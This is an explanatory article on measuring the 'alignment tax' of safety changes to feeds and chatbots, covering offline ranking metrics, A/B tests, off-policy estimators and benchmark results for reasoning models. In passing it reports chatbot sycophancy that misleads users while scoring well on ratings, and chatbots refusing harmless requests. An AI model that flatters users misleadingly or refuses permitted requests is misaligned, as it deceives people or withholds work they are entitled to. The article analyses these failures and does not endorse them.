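# Offline metrics and the real cost and benefit of safety interventions

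## What is measured when a safety change is said to cost something

A *safety intervention* is a change meant to reduce the harm done by a recommender feed (the ranked stream of posts or videos on a service such as Facebook, YouTube or TikTok) or a chatbot such as ChatGPT. For example, a company may demote misleading posts in a feed, or make a chatbot decline dangerous requests or flatter its users less. Such changes can also make a product less useful or less popular, and AI researchers call this loss the *alignment tax*. Companies usually estimate it from scores computed on stored data and from live tests that last a week or two. Both methods can misstate the loss and what the intervention achieves.

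Suppose a team has built a classifier for clickbait, headlines that promise more than the article delivers, to rank such posts lower. On last month's logs the new ranking scores worse than the old one, largely because people did click on the clickbait. The team tests it on a small share of users anyway, and after two weeks those users open the app slightly less often than everyone else. Someone must then decide whether the company can accept that lower usage.

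*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) uses internal posts to reconstruct a very similar decision at Facebook in 2020. The company had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and its data scientists trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and to demote them. In early tests the model made objectionable posts less visible, but it also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved that version. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told the reporters that the company never makes a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

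### From stored data to launch

Offline evaluation comes first because it takes few resources and puts no user at risk. Engineers take a log of past behaviour, hide part of it, let the new algorithm produce recommendations from the rest, and count how well those match the hidden part. One common score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is higher when the items a user clicked are near the top of the list. Castells and Jannach (2023) point out in *Recommender Systems* that the test data predate the recommendations, and that no user ever receives the recommendations being evaluated. An *offline metric* can therefore measure how well a new ranking fits past behaviour, but not how users would react to a feed with less clickbait.

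The remaining candidates go on to an *A/B test*, a live experiment that randomly assigns some users to the new version and compares them with users on the current one. The team can now observe clicks, purchases, time spent and return visits. Companies can run only a limited number of live tests, because each one takes up traffic and exposes some customers to a product that may be worse. They therefore tend to stop a test when the difference reaches statistical significance or the available time runs out. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice, based on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical tests ran from three days to three months, depending on how often people use the product, and platforms with over 10 million monthly users ran at least 10,000 tests a year. The paper also cites a survey of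 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

People then decide whether to launch the change. The participants in that workshop agreed that a measured effect is one of several inputs to this decision, alongside judgements about drawbacks and benefits that the aggregate numbers don't capture. If everyone gets the change, there is no comparison group left for measuring its later effects. Some companies therefore keep a *holdout*, a random group that goes without one or more changes for months or years.

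Chatbot updates pass through a similar sequence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's review process at that time. OpenAI first ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and expert staff tried the model by hand. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm a malicious user might do. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. A reply that pleases users but misleads them could do well on all of these measures.

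### Four levels of objective

People often say that platforms "maximise engagement", which can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on an earlier workshop of industry and academic experts to distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a metric. The last column applies these levels to the clickbait case.

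| Level | What it steers | Typical measures | Clickbait demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline | Goals of a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts | Disappears among thousands of other changes |
| Holdback | Team goals over 6–12 months, against a holdout group | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality | Counts as part of a bundle of launches |
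| Launch | Whether to ship a feature after 1–2 weeks of testing | Change in clicks, impressions, quality | Shows slightly fewer sessions |
| Ranking function | Which post goes where | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality | Enters as a penalty on a post's score |

Company leaders care most about the top row but make most of their decisions using evidence from the launch row. This works as long as gains in the launch row tend to lead to gains in the top row, which is an empirical question.

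Every row of the table also includes measures of quality. Some companies count reducing harm among their own goals. Practitioners with two decades of work in and on large platforms, writing for Lawfare, dispute that companies care only about engagement. They argue that a firm that wants its platform to last also has to think about the platform's health.

Much confusion about the cost of a safety change comes from substituting one measure for another. *Engagement* is what a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. *Retention* is whether the user chooses to come back, often counted as daily active users. A *quality signal* is a score for an item that does not depend on the viewer, such as a clickbait or toxicity score. Logs do not record *user welfare*, meaning whether people are better off for having used the product. Surveys come closest to measuring it. Platforms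 ask whether a post was worth the reader's time, or how satisfied people are overall, but Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Facebook document that calls sentiment measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". These measures can diverge for a single clickbait post, which may get a click and a poor quality score, waste five minutes of the user's time, and leave retention unchanged until the user stops opening the app.

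### Cost as a difference between two outcomes

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines the alignment tax broadly as any additional cost of aligning an AI system, that is, of getting it to do what people intend. Leike divides it into a performance tax (the aligned model does worse at something than an unaligned one), a development tax (researcher time, computing and payment for human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). For InstructGPT, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed that development cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3 itself, and the process took about nine months. Most published estimates cover only the performance tax, and often only the drop in a benchmark score after safety training, the measure given in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

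Every version of the definition contains a comparison. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes this explicit by defining the tax as extra cost relative to an unaligned alternative. For a feed or chatbot already in use, the alternative is the same product without the change. Let *Y*₁(*t*) be a user's outcome at time *t* if the company makes the change and keeps it, and *Y*₀(*t*) the same user's outcome at the same time if it never does. Then

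cost at time *t* = average of [*Y*₀(*t*) − *Y*₁(*t*)]

over some stated group of people, where *Y* is something the company would like more of. Statisticians call *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ *potential outcomes*, since only one of them ever happens to any given person. Random assignment gets round this on average: the users who did not receive the change show roughly what would have happened to those who did.

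Suppose, with invented numbers, that in week two the comparison group averages 10.00 sessions per user per week and the group with less clickbait averages 9.95. The cost is then 0.05 sessions, or 0.5%. If by month six the averages are 9.80 and 9.86, the cost is −0.06 sessions, a negative alignment tax, which means the safer version also does better. Both figures are correct, but they measure the effect at different dates, and the later one is more useful to a company that intends to keep the change for years.

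To account for permanent changes, Sigerson and colleagues write the outcome as a function of the whole sequence of treatments a user has received. Launching the demotion means leaving it on, but a two-week test covers only two weeks of that sequence, so analysts have to estimate the effect of the rest.

The choice of *Y* can determine, before anyone runs a test, whether a safety change will count as a cost. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a points system in which a like earned one point and a substantial comment 30. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, citing internal memos, that time spent fell while daily use mostly improved, so the change was a loss by one measure and a gain by the other. In April 2020 a team proposed removing the boost that the algorithm gave to posts likely to travel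 down long chains of reshares. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was open to testing the idea, but the team's leader reported after the meeting that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Since MSI counted comments and reshares, removing a boost for posts that attract them was almost certain to lower it. A drop in MSI mattered to a company that had made MSI its goal, but it was much weaker evidence about whether people would leave.

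The time horizon matters, as in the invented numbers, and executives know it. When Zuckerberg announced the 2018 change, he forecast that time spent and some engagement would fall but that the business would benefit in the long run.

How large a loss looks also depends on the population it is measured against. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group summarising court filings against Instagram's owner, Meta, alleges that by 2020 the company's growth team had estimated that a private-by-default setting would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly active teens a year. Whether or not the allegation is true, the figure has the right form because it gives an outcome, a group and a period. The same loss would look minor as a share of all Instagram users. An average can also make a change look more widespread than it is, because a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them and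 no change for the rest.

Who bears the burden of a safety change is a separate question from how large the burden is. Restrictions on a chatbot or image generator fall partly on people with legitimate requests. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, whose safety measures made some acceptable uses harder. Inside a company, the burden may fall on particular managers. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified in August 2026 that Instagram had declined to turn on its break reminder by default because of the expected trade-off with core metrics. According to *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Volichenko described a fear of large declines that several levels of leadership would have had to explain to their superiors. Those declines were a forecast, and teenagers bore the risk of leaving the reminder off. Measuring a safety change's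 effects can also put users at risk. According to a sealed document described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), TikTok kept about 15 million Americans on an older, less safe feed for up to a year to see whether the safer one was less "sticky".

### Benefit

Benefit takes the same form. If *H* is the amount of some harm,

benefit at time *t* = average of [*H*₀(*t*) − *H*₁(*t*)],

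the harm avoided, and it depends just as much on the harm chosen, the date and the people counted. Instagram's break reminder illustrates both formulas at once. Roughly two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up its excessive-use features while they were optional. With so few users affected, the outcomes with and without the tool were nearly equal. It cost Instagram almost nothing and can have protected very few people.

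In practice, the benefit of a safety change is harder to measure than the loss. Session counts are complete, collected automatically and available the next morning. Harm is usually measured as exposure, such as the number of views of posts that a classifier or a survey model considers bad, and the effect of those views remains unknown. A team can therefore have a precise estimate of the loss and only a vague one of the gain when it decides whether to launch. Someone also has to judge how much harm must be avoided to justify a given loss of sessions, because no formula converts one into the other. Facebook's choice in 2020 implied a strict standard, since the approved version gave up some of the reduction in objectionable posts to bring the measured loss of sessions to zero. For language models, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety, fit with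 user preferences and usefulness together, instead of assuming that a gain on one must be a loss on another.

Errors in these estimates matter because companies act on them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of safety training, observes that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when its tax is low, and Leike suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Overestimating the tax can lead a company to reject a worthwhile intervention, while underestimating it can lead the company to adopt one that it later quietly reverses.

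### Three gaps

Three gaps separate the numbers a company has from the cost and benefit it wants to know.

The *offline to live* gap is the difference between a change's score on stored data and its effect on real users. Logged clicks are reactions to the old ranking, so a new ranking that shows people different things can score badly because it differs from the old one, regardless of how they would have responded to it.

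A safety change can have different effects in the *short run and the long run* because users adjust to it. Someone who sees less clickbait may click less in the first week but trust the feed more after a few months. Someone whose chatbot refuses a harmless request may rephrase it the first time but switch to a competitor after the fifth refusal. The short-run effect is the one a typical test measures. The long-run effect is what remains once users have adjusted, usually months later. A *sign reversal* occurs when a short-run loss becomes a long-run gain, or the opposite.

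The last gap is between *measured users and everyone affected*. Short tests over-represent heavy users and miss anyone who did not open the app during the test. They also tend to count effects on viewers and leave out the people who make the posts. After Facebook's 2018 change, one Polish political party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and told Facebook's researchers that the algorithm was the reason. An A/B test on readers would have missed most of that shift. The party published the same posts for everyone, so the added negativity would have reached both arms of the test and cancelled out when they were compared.

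## Why offline ranking scores mispredict live results

To calculate nDCG for a new feed ranking, engineers use the clicks that people made under the old one. Each clicked post has a value of 1, every other post has a value of 0, and a post counts for less the further down the list it sits:

DCG = Σ *rel*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the ranking ÷ DCG of the best possible ranking

Here *i* is a position in the list, *rel*ᵢ is the value of the post in that position, and the sum runs over all positions. The best possible ranking has every clicked post at the top, so nDCG lies between 0 and 1. Some teams use graded values instead of 1 and 0, such as star ratings or the share of a video that someone watched.

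Suppose a feed showed a user four posts in the order A, B, C, D. The user clicked A, which is clickbait, and C. A safer ranker would have shown the posts in the order B, C, D, A.

| Position | Weight | Logged order | Safer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | A, clicked: 1.00 | B: 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | B: 0 | C, clicked: 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.50 | C, clicked: 0.50 | D: 0 |
| 4 | 0.43 | D: 0 | A, clicked: 0.43 |
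| DCG | | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| nDCG (DCG ÷ 1.63) | | 0.92 | 0.65 |

With two clicked posts, the best possible DCG is 1.00 + 0.63 = 1.63. Moving A from first place to last lowers the safer ranker's DCG by 0.57, and moving C up one place adds back only 0.13. A perfect score on this log requires A and C in the top two places, so engineers who tune a ranker to maximise nDCG will end up placing clickbait near the top.

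The user may have clicked A largely because it came first. If the feed had opened with B, the same user might have clicked B and C and never scrolled as far as A. On those clicks, the safer order would score 1.00 and the logged order 0.69. Or the user might have scrolled down to A anyway, in which case the safer order's low score was fair. The log contains only the clicks from the visit that happened, so the safer order scores 0.65 in either case.

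### How the old ranking shapes the test data

People can click only what a feed shows them. Castells and Jannach note that logs of behaviour usually have no negative entries, so each user-item pair holds either a 1 or a blank. A post the user would have loved but never saw counts the same as one the user scrolled past in annoyance. Most of a typical log is blank. The main table of KuaiRec, a research dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, covers 7,176 users and 10,728 videos and has entries for 16.3% of the pairs. Demoting some posts moves up others that the old ranker kept low, and those are the posts most likely to have blanks.

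Clicks depend on a post's position as well as its appeal. Peska and Vojtas (2020), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, name this position bias as one of the key obstacles to learning from clicks. A simple model calculates the chance of a click by multiplying the chance that a user looks at a position by the chance that a user who looks will click. For example, two posts might each attract a click from 25% of the people who look at them. If everyone looks at the first position and 40% look at the fourth, the post in the first position gets 25 clicks per 100 visits and the post in the fourth gets 10. Judged by logged clicks alone, the first post seems two and a half times as relevant, though the two are equally appealing.

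Popular items accumulate clicks in the same way, partly because recommenders show them to more people. Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) report an extreme case in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*. Recommending the most popular stories on the Swiss news site was the best strategy offline and the worst live. Methods that profiled readers in real time improved the live click-through rate by up to 35%. A list of popular stories matches many clicks in a log, but readers would probably have found those stories without help. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, point out that a recommender that predicted behaviour perfectly would suggest only what people were going to choose anyway.

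The way researchers split and clean the data adds further errors. In a random split, a model may train on Thursday's clicks and then be tested on Wednesday's. Hidasi and Czapp call this information leaking through time. It makes the test easier than live use and helps some algorithms more than others. They also found another leak in MovieLens10M, a widely used set of film ratings. Nearly 18% of its user–timestamp pairs had more than one rating, and the file was sorted by film number, so many users appeared to have rated films in the same order. When they removed the part of a model that learns sequences, its accuracy on this dataset fell by about a quarter, although the sequences it had learned were largely a product of the sorting.

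Filtering the data changes which users an offline score describes. Peska and Vojtas began with two and a half years of visits to a Czech travel agency's website by 370,000 users. After they dropped people with too few visits and kept only those who appeared both before and after a cut-off date, the test set had 970 users. This was reasonable for their purpose, since a recommender needs some history to work from, but the resulting score describes returning customers. Shortening the training period can also reverse which method scores higher. In one of Hidasi and Czapp's tests, a neural model beat a simpler method by 5.7% when both trained on the full data and lost to it by 29.6% when both trained on the last 14 days.

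Sampling can also make a weak model look better than it is. To save computation, many researchers rank the item a user chose against 100 random items instead of the whole catalogue. Hidasi and Czapp calculate that an item a model ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 has a better than 90% chance of appearing in the top 20 of such a test. They drew these examples from published research, and a company with its own data and live traffic may well be more careful.

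Finally, the recommender keeps changing after launch. Engineers retrain it on new clicks, which are responses to its own rankings. A demoted post gets fewer views and so fewer clicks, and the next version of the model may rank it even lower. Users' tastes can also shift. Even with better logging, a test on last month's log would miss these changes.

### Reweighting the log

*Off-policy evaluation* tries to correct for the old system's choices by giving more weight to visits in which it happened to do what the new system would do more often. The standard method is the inverse-propensity estimator. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, write it in essentially this form:

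estimated value of the new system = (1/*n*) Σ [π_new(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π_old(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)] × *r*ᵢ

The log contains *n* visits. For visit *i*, *x*ᵢ is the information the system had about the user, *a*ᵢ is the post it showed, and *r*ᵢ is the result, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the old and new systems show that post to that user.

In an invented example, a system fills one slot with one of two posts. The old system shows clickbait on 90% of visits and a plain news report on 10%. People click the clickbait 30% of the time and the report 20% of the time, so the log of 1,000 visits has 270 clicks on clickbait and 20 on the report. A safer system would show clickbait on 20% of visits and the report on 80%. To estimate its click rate from the old log, each clickbait click gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each click on the report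 gets a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8. The estimate is (60 + 160)/1,000, or 22%, which exactly matches the safer system's true click rate. The old system's rate was 29%, so the safer one would lower the immediate click rate by seven percentage points.

The method removes the effect of the old system's selections, provided that the system selected items partly at random and stored the probabilities. However, its estimates are noisy. If the report had by luck received 26 clicks instead of 20, the estimate would have risen from 22% to nearly 27%, so six more clicks in a thousand visits would have removed most of the apparent loss.

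If the old system never showed the report, the method fails. Suppose it showed clickbait on all 1,000 visits and got 300 clicks. Each click has a weight of 0.2 and the report adds nothing, so the estimate is 6%, while the true value is still 22%. The estimate is correct only under *common support*, which means the old system must have had some chance of showing anything the new one might show. Many rankers show the highest-scoring posts every time, so the old probability of every other choice is zero. If a missing post would have earned clicks, the error always makes the new system look worse than it is.

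Konishi and colleagues describe two related methods. The *direct method* trains a model to predict the result for every possible choice, including those absent from the log, and is biased if that model is wrong. The *doubly robust* method combines the model with reweighting, which usually reduces the noise, but neither method can provide real evidence about a post that nobody saw.

Whole feeds are much harder to evaluate offline than single slots, because there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order ten posts from a hundred, and any log covers a tiny fraction of them. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) also found that off-policy estimates ranked recommenders reliably only when the goal matched the behaviour in the log. This is a problem for safety work, which usually aims to stop ranking purely by that behaviour. Bonin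 and colleagues instead had language models compare pairs of recommendation lists, and the resulting rankings stayed stable when they changed the relative weight of accuracy, novelty and diversity. They propose this as an extra screening step before live tests.

### How well offline scores have predicted live results

Researchers have often compared offline scores with live results, but the studies and company reports cited here concern recommenders built to be relevant or profitable, and none tested a safety intervention. They show how far offline scores can be trusted in general, but any conclusion about clickbait demotion requires further argument.

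The most favourable results come from a simulation with an ideal log. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested eleven recommenders in six artificial environments, most of them with 1,000 users and 1,700 items. The initial ratings came from randomly chosen user–item pairs, so no earlier ranker had influenced the data. Each recommender then suggested items step by step and retrained on the responses. In one environment, users grew fonder of topics they saw often but got bored if a topic appeared too many times in a row.

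Offline scores correlated with users' average ratings of what they were shown, and the correlation was strong for nDCG in the environment with changing tastes. Past a certain point, though, further gains in nDCG brought only small gains in ratings. The ranking of the recommenders also depended on how much data they started with.

This design favored the offline scores in two ways. The eleven recommenders included one that made random picks and an "oracle" with access to every item's true rating, and a correlation is easier to find across a wide range of quality. The simulation also had no equivalent of clickbait, since users liked the items they rated highly.

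Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, tested whether ordinary logs rank models the same way as much fuller feedback. They tested 45 models in 97 configurations on MovieLens and 123 on KuaiRec. For MovieLens, the fuller feedback came from 51 people who said how interested they were in watching each film on a pooled list. For KuaiRec, it came from a second table in which 1,411 users were exposed to 3,327 videos, with entries for 99.6% of user-video pairs.

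Parajuli and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. The highest value on MovieLens was 0.43, which means the two rankings agreed on about 71% of pairs, leaving ties aside. The best value was 0.29 for the target they considered most practical, whether the top ten contained films people were very interested in. The model that did best on the fuller feedback came 40th in the log-based ranking that agreed best with that target.

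On KuaiRec, tau was negative for every design Parajuli and colleagues tried, from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, someone choosing between two models from the log would have picked the wrong one about four times in five. The setup may explain part of this, because the KuaiRec tables have no usable time order and some of the models treated the share of a video watched as if it were a rating. Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Their fuller feedback is still offline data, so the study covers the quality of the log but not anything that changes once a system is live.

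Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, tested five versions of a recommender live on each of five services (three online shops, a wholesale supplier and a video-streaming site) and measured click-through for 18 days. They scored each version offline with a standard form of recall, the share of hidden items that a model recommends. The version with the best offline score was also the best live 12.86% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random.

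They then changed the score so that it predicted each interaction only from the same user's earlier ones and gave less credit for recommending popular items. At the best setting, an item with one-hundredth of another's popularity counted about four times as much. This score picked the live winner 34.29% of the time.

The improvement makes sense because popularity and leakage distort logged data, but the percentages are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. They match 9 and 24 correct picks out of 70, and 14 list lengths on each of five services would give 70 picks. Picks for different list lengths on the same service are far from independent. The researchers also chose the best popularity correction after trying 21 values on the same data. All five versions on a service used the same basic algorithm, so the live differences between them may have been small.

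Peska and Vojtas computed 18 offline metrics for 800 variants of a recommender and tested 12 of the variants live on the travel agency's website. Scores such as nDCG correlated positively with clicks and later visits for people who had seen few pages. For people who had viewed more tours, novelty and diversity mattered more. Simple regressions that combined several offline metrics predicted the live results fairly well, though they were fitted to only 12 live variants. *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, 2015) had already combined accuracy with diversity, coverage and serendipity to predict live results. According to Kasalický and colleagues, that work did not produce a formula that holds everywhere.

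Reviewers sometimes describe the older evidence differently. In 2016, Rossetti and colleagues compared offline results with a user study on films. Peska and Vojtas report that both methods ranked the algorithms similarly, with some exceptions, while Krauth and colleagues list the study among those that found inconsistencies; both descriptions can be true. Peska and Vojtas also point to a 2017 job recommendation competition in which most of the teams invited to a live round maintained their offline performance.

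### What companies report

Company accounts mostly agree that offline gains often fail to appear in live tests. In *150 successful machine learning models*, Bernardi and colleagues (2019) draw on about 150 customer-facing applications at the travel site Booking.com. One lesson they report is that a model's performance is not the same as business performance. In *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models*, Song, Miao and Kumar (2024) of the delivery company DoorDash call the gap between offline and live results common and persistent.

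The most detailed recent account is from Pinterest, where Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated a model that predicts which adverts will lead to a purchase or similar action. sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026), a summary of their post, reports that the new models cut one measure of prediction error by 20–45% offline. In live tests, advertisers' cost per action stayed the same or rose slightly.

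The team checked whether the old model's dominance explained this. If the rest of the system had adapted to the old model, the new one should have done better as it took over more of the traffic. They raised its share from about 20% to about 70% and saw no improvement. They found instead that some information the model relied on in training was missing when it ran live, including how many conversions an advert had produced over the past 1 to 90 days. Different parts of the model were also running on different versions. Even after the team fixed these problems, better predictions sometimes didn't help because later stages of the advertising system limited the result. Biased logs are therefore only one possible reason for a gap between offline and live results, and apparently not an important one in this case.

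Airbnb's experience was more encouraging over a longer period. A summary of *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019) charts gains in nDCG alongside gains in live bookings as the company introduced successive models. The first neural network made no difference to bookings, and the summary notes that the charts omit failed attempts, which outnumbered the successes. Charts of launched models show that offline and live gains can go together, but they give no information about models that scored badly offline and never reached users.

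These results suggest that offline scores are more useful for ruling out poor candidates than for choosing between good ones. The scores correlated strongly with live results when the candidates ranged from random to near-perfect, but weakly when they were variants of the same algorithm. Most companies already use offline scores this way, to decide which candidates to test live.

### When an offline estimate beats an A/B test

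A/B tests make mistakes too, and Konishi and colleagues found conditions in which they make more than an offline estimate does. They used KuaiRec's nearly complete table to simulate two video recommenders, so they knew which was better. They then simulated an A/B test 10,000 times, each time picking the recommender with the higher average. When the two recommenders were fairly similar, this method chose the worse one 27.49% of the time, while an inverse-propensity estimate from one recommender's log did so only 9.05% of the time.

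The explanation is in the noise of a difference between two estimates, *V*_A and *V*_B:

Var(*V*_A − *V*_B) = Var(*V*_A) + Var(*V*_B) − 2 Cov(*V*_A, *V*_B)

An A/B test measures each recommender on a separate group of users. One group may happen to contain keener viewers, and nothing in the other group offsets that, so the covariance between the two estimates is zero. The offline method estimates both recommenders from the same visits, so a lucky sample raises both estimates, and most of that error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the simulated A/B test, about 20% of all trials overrated the worse recommender while underrating the better one, compared with about 3% for the offline method.

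The advantage depends on the two recommenders being similar, because as they diverge, some weights become very large and the offline estimates become unstable. It also depends on knowing the old system's exact probabilities. The simulations were also small by industry standards, with 50 to 500 samples in the main experiments, whereas a large platform can put enough users in each group to remove much of this noise. Konishi and colleagues' own method still uses live tests. It applies the same reweighting to data from both groups of an A/B test, and it reached a 5% error rate with 100–200 samples, where simple averages needed 350–400.

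A modest safety change could meet these conditions. Demoting a small share of posts leaves most feeds unchanged, so the old and new systems are similar. A company that adds a little randomness to its ranking and stores the probabilities could then get a useful estimate of the immediate effect on clicks. If the change rebuilds the feed, the weights would be too extreme for a useful estimate.

### Which way the error runs for a safety change

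None of the results above measures how much offline scores misjudge safety changes. The direction of the error depends on the change and has to be inferred from how the scores work.

Offline metrics are likely to overstate the clicks lost to a demotion. The old ranker put the demoted posts where people would click them and gave their replacements few chances to earn clicks. This error grows the more the old ranker favored harmful posts, so a demotion may score worst on the feeds that need it most. Some of the loss can still be real, and would appear even in a perfect log, because higher-quality posts often attract fewer clicks than lower-quality ones when people see both equally.

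Offline scores could also understate how much other changes worsen the feed. If a company replaces borderline posts with safe and very popular ones, the new feed may match the log well but disappoint people live, as the popular stories did at swissinfo.ch. Filtering out posts that people read without clicking doesn't lower a click-based nDCG, even if readers valued those posts. Offline results can also overstate the benefit of a change. If a harm classifier relies on information that is missing when it runs live, as Pinterest's model did, it may catch far fewer bad posts than its offline results suggested.

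Teams are more likely to discover that an offline score overrates a change than that it underrates one. The A/B test that follows an overrated change will often reveal the error, but a team may drop an underrated change, and then nobody collects the live data that would have shown the mistake. A company's launch record could therefore make offline scores look reliable even if the company had wrongly rejected many safety changes because of them. The company could check for this by running small live tests on a few randomly chosen rejected changes.

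## Benchmark estimates of the alignment tax in language models

Developers of language models have their own offline metric, the *benchmark*: a fixed set of questions and a rule for marking the answers. The correct answer to a maths problem stays the same whichever model people used last month, so benchmarks avoid the bias that an old ranking leaves in logged clicks. To estimate the alignment tax, researchers run a benchmark before and after safety training and subtract:

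alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

Sun and colleagues let the researcher pick any set of general tests, and under their definition a model that improves from 70% to 72% has a tax of minus two points. Some other definitions don't allow a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, defines the tax as the drop in score, or zero if the score doesn't drop. The average of such taxes over many models could never fall below zero, even if half the models had improved.

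Subtracting the safer model's benchmark score from the original model's gives each test question a fixed weight, regardless of how often real users ask similar questions. The safer model's refusals of harmless requests affect its score only if the benchmark includes such requests. The calculation also leaves out the extra time and computing the safer model needs, and how users respond to it.

### Early estimates

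According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Amanda Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax in 2021, as the possibility that an aligned model is weaker than the raw one. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. Jan Leike recalls in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the first version got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by including some of the original training text in the new training.

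Human raters nevertheless liked the aligned model much better, so the tax was strongly negative when measured by their preferences, though positive on the benchmarks. On prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's playground, raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

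That result doesn't apply to every safety change. InstructGPT was trained to do what people asked, which raw language models are bad at, and Leike notes that the comparison left out content restrictions. Training a model to decline requests could affect the people making them very differently.

### Reasoning models

The largest recent estimates come from *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, the model writes a short, fixed passage of reasoning and then refuses. In the other set, sampled from a dataset called SafeChain, it reasons at length before responding.

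They then tested the model on competition maths (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH500). To measure harm, they asked it 1,000 new harmful questions and scored the answers with an automated moderator.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
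| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The tax was 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but erased all the model's gains from reasoning training. Its examples all contain the same short reasoning passage, so the model may have learned to stop reasoning as well as to refuse. Some of the figures are also imprecise. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point drop with SafeChain amounts to three problems.

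The measured tax also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Reasoning training had made the model much more willing to answer harmful questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that advanced reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models. Measured against the original Qwen, the SafeChain version has a negative tax, since it scores 15.5 points higher on reasoning, but it is nearly twice as likely to give a harmful answer.

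Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, this time using only GPQA to measure reasoning. After SafeChain training, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost one point (two of 198 questions), but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO32B, lost eight points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less because the SafeChain examples, which another DeepSeek model had generated, resembled what it already wrote.

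They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. Their evidence comes only from a fairly crude recipe of five passes over 1,000 safety examples. In its creators' own tests, SafeChain had improved reasoning on some benchmarks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists several gentler methods, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, although DirectRefusal's results might suggest the opposite.

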